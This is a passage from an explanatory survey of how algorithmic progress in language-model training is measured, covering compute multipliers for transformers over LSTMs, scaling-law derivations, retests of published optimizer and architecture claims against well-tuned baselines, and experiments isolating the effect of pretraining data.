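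Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the group used estimates from other papers: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.6 for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and 3 for better datasets. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, but 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The group then trained the LSTM, the Retro transformer and the modern transformer at eight sizes each, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 to 11.2 million for the LSTMs. They gave all three designs the same budget for tuning the learning rate. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 as the part of the loss that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest.

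The lines for the two transformers were nearly parallel, so the modern one's advantage stayed about the same at every scale. The gap between SGD and Adam was also nearly constant. But the LSTM's loss fell more slowly than the transformer's as compute grew. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, with both architectures unchanged.

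A short derivation explains why the multiplier moves. Suppose that the old and new methods follow

L_old = E + a × C^(−p) and L_new = E + b × C^(−q)

where C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss, a and b are constants, and p and q measure how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. A developer trains the new model with compute C. The old method needs some larger amount C′ to reach the same loss, so

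a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p). The compute multiplier is C′/C, or

(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is a constant. That is the case most earlier studies assumed. If q is larger than p, the multiplier grows with compute and has no upper limit as long as both power laws hold. (Gundlach and colleagues formally define the multiplier at the old model's compute, but their published figures match their fitted curves only at the new model's.)

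They estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trend among notable models. Since 4.2^0.34 is about 1.63, the exponent q/p − 1 must be about 0.34, so ten times more compute makes the advantage 2.2 times larger. The group's ablations used about 10^15 FLOP, and the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that they use for 2023 is about ten million times more. Over that range, the advantage grows from 7.9 to about 2,000.

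### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent improvement is the change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI under Jared Kaplan recommended that parameters grow as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With a hundred times more compute, a developer would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate, so the developer should increase each tenfold. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, the parameters the team left out of its count, and a fixed warm-up period that took up too much of the shorter training runs.

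Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wasted, without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then found how much less compute a correctly balanced model would need for the same loss. The two rules are close in the range Kaplan's team tested. At larger scales, models that follow Kaplan's rule are trained on too little text, and the shortage grows with compute. The saving is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and, in the first version of the paper, nearly tenfold at 2 × 10^23. This is an upper estimate of how much compute the correction saved in practice, because developers who never followed Kaplan's rule closely had less to gain from abandoning it.

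### Rebuilding the 2023 total

At the compute of 2023, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (before rounding) | about 3,360 | 100% |

The factor of 2.6 combines the measured 1.33 for the modern refinements with an estimated factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is about a sixth of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whereas the first version's total was within a factor of about 3 of it.

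These results partly support the claim that algorithmic ideas get too much credit. Researchers have published many refinements to the transformer, but the ones tested in the ablations add up to very little. The results contradict the stronger claim that an LSTM with the same data and compute would have performed about as well, because a single architectural idea accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain.

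The transformer's contribution was this large only because compute grew, so it is unclear whether to credit the idea or the scale. By a rough calculation from the figures above, the Retro transformer is about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP (7.9 divided by 1.33) and about 1,300 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with balanced scaling (352 times 3.7). Going from an LSTM at the smaller budget to a Retro transformer at the larger one therefore raises effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, about 17-billion-fold. The architecture accounts for a factor of about 6 of that growth if it arrives before the scaling, and about 1,300 if it arrives after.

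| Order of adding | Log share of architecture | Log share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, then compute | 8% | 92% |
| Compute, then architecture | 30% | 70% |
| Average (Shapley share) | 19% | 81% |

The starting point of 10^15 FLOP is arbitrary, and a different one would change the percentages. But compute has the larger share in either order, and most of the architecture's share depends on its interaction with compute. The transformer also influenced the growth in compute, since developers might never have used so much on LSTMs. An LSTM has to process a text in sequence, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once during training and so makes much better use of thousands of chips. Counting only operations leaves out this advantage.

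Forethought uses the first version's curves to estimate what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. On those curves, efficiency rises 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute follows its historical path. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to the transformer.

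### How the reference model sets the growth rate

If multipliers grow with compute, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old model is the reference. For example, a developer could train a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same method but 4.2 times more compute than the year before. In this example, the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the mixture-of-experts design is always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

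| Year | Training compute | Multiplier over the LSTM | Multiplier over the dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |

Algorithmic progress is 63% a year in the third column and zero in the fourth, and both columns describe the same models correctly. The 63% figure measures how much worse off developers would be if they went back to LSTMs, which no longer matters to anyone who trains models. A developer could keep measuring 63% a year indefinitely without discovering anything.

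The regressions on published models are vulnerable to this problem. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes further and treats the result as conclusive evidence against the usual forecasting model, in which capability is the level of algorithms multiplied by training compute.

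### An earlier study with two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) suspected before Gundlach's group did that the transformer's value depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. It estimated most of the multipliers from the papers that had introduced each method. The original transformer paper, for example, compared systems for translating English into German and French, and the best rival in each language was a group of models working together. The German one needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, 23 times the basic transformer's 3.3 × 10^18, and the French one needed about 50 times the compute of the larger transformer. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the transformer's multiplier at 20 to 50, although both figures are generous, since combining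 several models uses a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy. The first version of Gundlach's paper extrapolates to a multiplier of 91 for the compute of 2017.

Their other large estimates are 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models. They classify both as compute-dependent. Rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they classify as compute-independent, get about 1.7 each. Josephson, one of the authors, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances supplied perhaps 99% of the historical gain. That figure seems to come from comparing the multipliers directly. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates give 86 to 89%, close to Gundlach's 88%. The agreement is partly luck, because the multipliers are measured against different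 baselines and come from papers whose authors had a strong incentive to show their method at its best.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments with small GPT-2 models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training.

| Change | Multiplier, 50M parameters | Multiplier, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
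| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The authors read the first four rows as confirmation that these methods help at every scale. The methods did help at both sizes, but the combined multiplier fell by almost half when the model became about twice as large. If that continued, the gain would soon disappear. Two sizes and unfinished training runs are too little evidence to establish either that trend or that the gains are independent of compute. The combined gains are close to the products of the separate ones (3.65 and 1.92), so the experiment doesn't reproduce the large shortfall that Gundlach's group found. FlashAttention had a multiplier of about 1, although it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

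The last two rows are even weaker evidence. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and nobody expected it to lower the training loss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* made this objection and concluded that the experiments don't show whether the gains depend on compute. The figures for the larger model also appear to contain a mistake. Both attention variants reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the authors' definition. The evidence for scale dependence therefore comes almost entirely from Gundlach's scaling runs.

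### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in those runs used only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, while the figures for 2023 apply to a model trained with 65,000 times as much, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated much further. If an LSTM is 1,300 times less efficient than that transformer, it would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, and no one has trained a standard LSTM with anything close to that much compute.

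Small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the gains when extrapolated this far. If the LSTM's exponent were 7% higher and the gap at 10^15 FLOP stayed the same, the transformer's advantage in 2023 would be about four times smaller. Between the paper's two versions, for example, the measured gap at small scale rose from 6.28 to 7.9, while the extrapolated gain from LSTM to transformer fell from 725 to 352. Published exponents for transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the data and the tokenizer. It is much more certain that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than how large it becomes, since the gap already widened within the range the group tested.

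The transformer's measured advantage also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which lies on a trend line through notable models but is far below the largest training runs of 2023. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and at that level the advantage would be about four times larger on the same curves.

A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their settings from a careful 2017 study of LSTMs, chose a single layer because it did best at these sizes, and turned off dropout, which lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large improvement from one setting suggests that others may remain. The researchers concede that they could have missed a set of "golden" hyperparameters, and that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers. Poor settings can also make a method look worse than it is, as happened with the optimizer SGD.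 Researchers long thought it hopeless for training transformers, and in this group's runs it performed very badly with large batches (many examples per adjustment). With small batches and high momentum, a setting that carries earlier adjustments forward, it came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW.

Earlier studies of exponents had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster than LSTMs on speech. But a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference between pure transformers and hybrids that contained an LSTM, and a 2017 study found none between LSTMs and another recurrent design. The 2017 study is weak evidence against Gundlach's result because both of its architectures were recurrent. Gundlach's experiments may also have understated the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens, too short for the transformer's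 ability to look back over a long text to help much.

The twofold multiplier for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies of how these models scale. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both it keeps rising with compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reads a third study as showing a threefold gain when one parameter in eight is active and a sixfold gain when one in 32 is. The commenter adds that these models need several times more text per active parameter than dense ones, so a comparison that gives both kinds the same amount of text will underestimate them. Replacing the twofold gain with a scale-dependent sevenfold gain would raise the total for 2023 to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to 97%. This would strengthen the conclusion about small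 refinements and make mixture-of-experts a second important architectural idea alongside the transformer.

All these multipliers measure loss on web text for a given number of operations, so they miss gains in speed. RMSNorm, for instance, cut the compute needed by less than a tenth, but its inventors reported that it shortened running times by 7 to 64%. The method also leaves out instruction tuning and other post-training.

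The largest omission is data. Every model in the experiments learned from the same web corpus, so the results don't measure the effect of better data. Some readers nonetheless attributed the gap between the paper's total and the 22,000-fold estimate to data, and took this as support for the view that most progress comes from data. In the paper's first version the gap was only about threefold, and others inferred that data could have contributed no more than that in eleven years.

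One of the paper's co-authors rejected the first reading in an online discussion, writing that the group does not claim that data fills the gap, and certainly not that data explains the broader improvement in capabilities. The second reading fails for a similar reason. Both the 22,000-fold estimate and the retraining experiments are based on loss, which can miss much of the benefit of better data. The co-author also finds the close match with the older estimate reassuring but not essential. The two main findings are that much of the gain needed scale and that scale dependence makes the measurements behave strangely, and the co-author holds that both would stand even if the total were off by a factor of ten. The co-author thinks the results point to many specific changes that made specific differences to what models can do and that are hard to add up in the same units.

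## Published improvements retested against well-tuned baselines

In the retraining experiments, most refinements to the transformer saved little compute. The papers that introduce such refinements often report larger gains, partly because of unequal tuning. Researchers adjust a new method many times while developing it, but they often run the older method, the baseline, with settings they copied or barely tried to improve. The measured gain then reflects the difference in tuning as well as the new idea.

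The learning rate shows how this can create a gain out of nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, fitted a formula for what a poor learning rate costs. If the batch size is right, the added loss is

h × (r + 1/r − 2)

where r is the learning rate divided by the best one, and h measures how sensitive the model is. For a model of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, their fitted values put h slightly above 0.02. Suppose that h is 0.02 and that an old and a new optimizer are equally good. Both reach a loss of 3.300 at their best learning rates, which are 0.004 for the old one and 0.001 for the new one.

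| Learning rate | Loss with old optimizer | Loss with new optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.423 | 3.310 |
| 0.001 | 3.345 | 3.300 |
| 0.002 | 3.310 | 3.310 |
| 0.004 | 3.300 | 3.345 |

If the inventors run both optimizers at a learning rate of 0.001, the new one reaches a loss 0.045 lower. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 and a scaling exponent of 0.1, the old optimizer would need 1.4 times as much compute to catch up. The inventors would therefore report a compute multiplier of 1.4, even though the new optimizer saves no compute. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the false multiplier would be about 2.2. Running both methods with the same settings favours the method that the settings suit. A fair test gives each method its own best learning rate and the same number of attempts to find it.

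### Retests from 2017 to 2021

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), an early retest of language models from DeepMind and Oxford, compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two designs from 2016: the recurrent highway network and a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. The researchers used a tuning program to choose the learning rate, dropout and a few other settings for each design. One comparison measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank for models of 24 to 28 million parameters.

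| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Lower scores are better, and the authors considered a gap of 1.0 to be larger than the noise. The oldest design moved from last place to first. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a plain LSTM could beat the state of the art.

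Tuning was only part of the reason. When Melis and colleagues removed variational dropout, which switches off the same neurons at every step through a text, the LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. When they instead used separate tables of word vectors for input and output, it rose to 63.2. Variational dropout and sharing one table are both algorithmic ideas that other researchers had recently published, so some of the credit belongs to these less prominent ideas rather than to the new cells.

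The problem was worse in metric learning, where researchers train networks to place similar images close together for uses such as image search. Many papers reported that a new loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that some papers had switched to a stronger pretrained network, and most had tuned their methods on the test images. Many also copied low baseline scores that seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose code set a key parameter of another classic loss to 1 when the best value is about 0.1.

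Musgrave's team tested each of 13 loss functions with the same network, 50 rounds of automated tuning, and separate images for tuning and testing. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer loss. On cars and retail products, the best newer losses beat it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Loss functions had improved somewhat in 13 years, but far less than the papers had claimed.

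*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO, in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Both algorithms limit how much each update can change the agent's behaviour, and researchers credited PPO's advantage to its new method for doing this, clipping. But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The team trained simulated walkers with all 16 combinations of four of these changes, tuning the learning rate for each. They also built a version of PPO without the extra changes and a version of TRPO with them. The extra changes affected the final reward more than the choice of algorithm did. Most of these changes are themselves small algorithmic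 ideas, so the experiment shows that researchers had credited the wrong idea, not that ideas were unimportant.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put more than 40 published changes to the transformer into one codebase and trained each variant on the same data and with the same settings as a 223-million-parameter baseline. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that implementation details matter a lot.

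This design has the same weakness as the learning-rate example, because the shared settings might suit the baseline best. To test for this, the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. This suggests that the shared settings weren't the only reason it lost to the baseline, but the check covered only one of the methods that failed.

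Several ideas improved on the baseline, lowering the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821 with RMSNorm, 1.789 with SwiGLU and 1.785 with a mixture of experts. RMSNorm and SwiGLU are now standard in open language models, and mixture-of-experts designs are common in the largest ones. A high failure rate among published ideas is therefore weak evidence of how much ideas contribute to progress, because a field that tries forty ideas and keeps four can still gain a lot from those four.

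Better training alone can also improve an old architecture. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, retrained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and raised its ImageNet accuracy from about 76% to 80.4%. Their recipe included newer ideas, such as blending pairs of training images. The training also ran for 600 passes over the data, compared with about 90 in the usual recipe, so some of the gain came from extra compute.

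### Optimizers for language models

Recent papers on optimizers have claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, and one claimed a factor of 3. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and stopped when nothing more helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, retuned the most sensitive settings for six more, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest model.

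Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers claimed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The paper introducing an optimizer called Soap, which used a separately tuned baseline, claimed a factor of 1.4, the closest of the claims to what Wen's team measured.

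A comparison can mislead even when the baseline has been tuned. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the optimizer they compared theirs against, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best rate much lower. In the retest, Sophia offered no significant speed-up for models below 500 million parameters. A comparison that stops early can also rank optimizers wrongly, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

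The best optimizers, Muon, Soap and Kron, were still about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW for models of up to 520 million parameters. They multiply each update by a matrix, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon's average benchmark score was 67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with compute, so tests on small models can either overstate or understate an improvement.

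The extrapolation may be too pessimistic. In the same experiments, these optimizers' advantage grew with the amount of data, and developers now often train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount. The developers of Kimi K2, one of the largest open models, chose a variant of Muon.

Careful retests can disagree. A study by Semenov and others, also from 2025, ranked two modified versions of AdamW above Muon, while Wen's team found the opposite. Wen's team mostly attributes the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches make each update noisier, which favours optimizers that average the noise away. The two teams also tuned the learning rate differently, so neither ranking holds for every training setup.

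### The AlgoPerf competitions

Researchers and companies in the MLCommons consortium created the AlgoPerf benchmark to settle such disputes with common rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, describes a "cycle of hype and abandonment" for new training algorithms. Entrants may change the training algorithm but not the model, and they must specify how to tune the algorithm. The organizers then use identical hardware to measure how long each entry takes to reach a target score on several tasks, including image recognition, speech and translation.

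The first competition drew 18 submissions and confirmed two gains. In the contest that allowed five tuning attempts per task, Distributed Shampoo, another optimizer that uses matrices, trained models about 28% faster on average than a tuned relative of AdamW. In the contest without tuning attempts, Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual planned decay of the learning rate with averaging, was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* the work needed to make the comparison fair. Before they adopted newer features of the two programming frameworks, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one than in the other, a difference about twice Distributed Shampoo's gain.

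*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the next round of results, in which each of 13 entries had to use one configuration for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long memory of past updates. But its settings phased in this mechanism over 500,000 steps, and the longest task took only about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the mechanism came twelfth, although it did very well on the language-modelling task.

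Muon had two entries, and one scored much higher than the other on a scale where 1 would mean an entry was the fastest on every task. To find out why, the organizers combined the two entries' settings and code. The better code divided Muon's extra matrix calculations among the processors, while the plain code repeated them on every processor.

| | Weaker entry's settings | Stronger entry's settings |
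|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 0.297 | 0.383 |
| Faster code | 0.314 | 0.423 |

A Shapley decomposition of these four scores attributes 77% of the improvement to the settings and 23% to the faster code. The algorithm was the same in all four cases. The faster code improved the scores by more than twice as much with good settings (0.040) as with poor ones (0.017), because faster steps help little if training is going badly.

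The organizers then tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers. With the best configuration for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 times the speed needed to meet the time limit, and NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, averaged 1.51 times. With one configuration for all tasks, NAdamW was slightly ahead, at 0.99 to Muon's 0.93. Whether Muon is the better algorithm therefore depends on how much tuning its user can do for each task.

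### Architecture changes at 1 to 8 billion parameters

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2021 transformer study with newer ideas and larger models. The researchers, at Tencent, trained a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens. The baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the ideas that had passed the earlier test. They compared average scores on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure random variation between runs.

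Of the 19 changes tested, six appeared to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. With that many tests, some of the six improvements could have been luck, and only two remained after a strict correction for the number of tests. Softpick, which lets a model ignore irrelevant tokens completely, added 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, a different arrangement of normalization, added 0.7 points, but training with it broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

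The title is more negative than the data. The researchers also trained seven of the promising changes to completion at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. But repeated runs of the smaller baseline varied by only about 0.2 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The strict correction used to avoid false gains also discards small real ones.

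Another reason for caution is that Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for every version. Wen's team found that rates more than ten times as high, from 0.004 to 0.008, generally worked best for models with 520 million parameters. Larger models usually need lower rates, but the gap is wide enough that the baseline may not have been well tuned. Some of the methods that failed may also need a larger model. The inventors of HyperConnections, one of these methods, reported success at a far larger scale, and Zhao's team tested a simplified version of it.

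Short training runs can also hide real differences. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that carefully tuned architectures were nearly indistinguishable at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, over four times as much text as Zhao's team used. The paper then describes 64 much longer runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu trained every model at two or three of its best learning rates, and the plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget.

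The main test was of Canon layers, which mix each token directly with the three before it. In all four combinations of model size and data, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, the layers saved about 30% of the training tokens, equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.4, and slowed each training step by only 2 to 3%. Allen-Zhu invented the method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but the baseline was demanding.

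Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to the transformer, has a more elaborate memory than an older design called gated linear attention. In the same runs, it scored higher than the older design at every size. But when both had Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other. Most of the apparent benefit of the elaborate memory had come from this mixing.

Wang's team fitted the learning-rate formula for *ArchSpace*, a platform whose protocol addresses several of these problems. Researchers compare a new architecture with its baseline at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then train 1-billion-parameter models on about 160 billion tokens. In the most thorough version, they retune the learning rate and batch size for the new design at each budget. They also publish failed attempts, which papers rarely include.

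### Tuning as accumulated knowledge

A retest against a well-tuned baseline measures what an idea adds at the time of the retest, which may differ from what it added when it was new. The LSTM was twenty years old when Melis and colleagues brought its perplexity down to 58.3, which required recent forms of dropout and about 1,500 automated trials. Someone who switched from an LSTM to a recurrent highway network in 2016 got a real improvement, because nobody yet knew how to get more from the LSTM.

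Good tuning also depends on algorithmic ideas. Wen's team used a scaling rule to predict the settings for its largest models from smaller ones. When the team checked the rule, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search. Without such rules, developers could hardly tune large models. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs cost about $100,000, so even trying three learning rates is expensive.

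When a gain disappears in a retest, the credit usually moves to another part of the model recipe. The regressions on published models count a better learning rate for AdamW as software progress, just as they do a new optimizer. The retests therefore support the view that named ideas get too much credit and careful engineering too little. They don't show that data deserves more credit, because nearly all of them kept the training data fixed.

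## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Other researchers have measured what data contribute by training the same model, with the same compute, on different text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public testbed for these experiments, with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and a standard training recipe at five scales, from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Entrants may change only the dataset. The paper's own 416 experiments, and similar ones in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), measured what individual steps of data preparation contribute.

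### From web pages to training text

Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Developers first extract the text of each page without its menus and boilerplate. Many older datasets used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which keep much of this clutter. Simple rules then remove pages in the wrong language, pages that repeat themselves and other obvious junk. These rules can discard more text than necessary. Penedo's team tested the rules behind an older dataset, C4, on the HellaSwag benchmark. The most helpful single rule dropped every line without closing punctuation, which removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules combined did better than that rule alone and removed only about 7%.

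The next step is deduplication, because the web is full of copies. Penedo's team used a method called MinHash, which reduces each page to 112 numbers. The chance that two pages agree on any one of these numbers equals their similarity, s, which is the share of their five-word sequences that both pages contain. The team sorted the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as duplicates if they agreed on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of that is

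1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which is 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and 99% for 0.85.

Deduplicating each of the 96 web snapshots separately worked much better than deduplicating them all together, although the researchers had expected that removing more duplicates would give better data. The separate method kept 20 trillion tokens. Deduplicating the snapshots together, starting with the newest, left 4 trillion, and models trained on those barely improved. It also removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The researchers then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, and the removed text gave the better model. Presumably good pages stay online for years, so newer snapshots contained them too, and the remaining text was heavy on advertisements and lists of keywords.

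Developers then score the remaining pages with a classifier and keep the best. Li's team trained a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs. Its training data was about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. Finally, developers mix in other sources, such as books and code, and decide how often to repeat the best material. The table gives some results from *DataComp-LM*, averaged over 22 tasks and scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100.

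| Change | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made text files to a better extractor | 1.4B | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Rules alone to rules and a classifier | 1.4B | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Classifier's good examples: Wikipedia to chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations | 6.9B | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Keep the top 20% of pages to keep the top 10% | 6.9B | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Mix books, code and reference works into C4 | 1.4B | 23.7 | 25.9 |
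| Mix the same sources into the team's best dataset | 1.4B | 31.1 | 29.9 |

How well a classifier filters data depends on the examples used to train it. When Wikipedia supplied the examples of good text, the filtered data did slightly worse than RefinedWeb, a dataset made without a classifier, which scored 36.9 at the same scale. Adding the sources that had improved C4 made the best dataset worse.

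The best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, easily beat FineWeb-Edu, the selection of educational pages that Penedo's team released in the same month. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 44.1 after 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and 41.9 after 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-Baseline therefore had a compute multiplier of more than 2 over a strong competitor. The paper is better known for a less informative comparison, in which a model from a longer run nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on these tasks with 6.6 times less compute. Meta had trained Llama 3 on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of about 20, so the last trillions of tokens probably added little. The DCLM model was also weaker at code and mathematics.

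### Millidge's argument and a test of it

In an August 2025 essay, Millidge generalizes from cases like these to the whole field, arguing from experience and acknowledging that the essay contains no detailed evidence. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba that is far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to a dataset that is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers measure. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations, because the models do better partly as a result of training that now prepares them for the tests throughout.

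The example mixes two causes, because more text also means more compute. Millidge's other example, Microsoft's Phi models, has a similar problem. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that synthetic text also passes on the abilities of the model that wrote it. To separate the causes, Millidge proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data, with the same compute for every run. Millidge expected the datasets to account for most of the gain.

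In September 2026, Patel and Han published a version of this experiment. They chose one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data built from pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, searched for the best split between parameters and tokens in each case, and tuned the learning rate. They scored the models with OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

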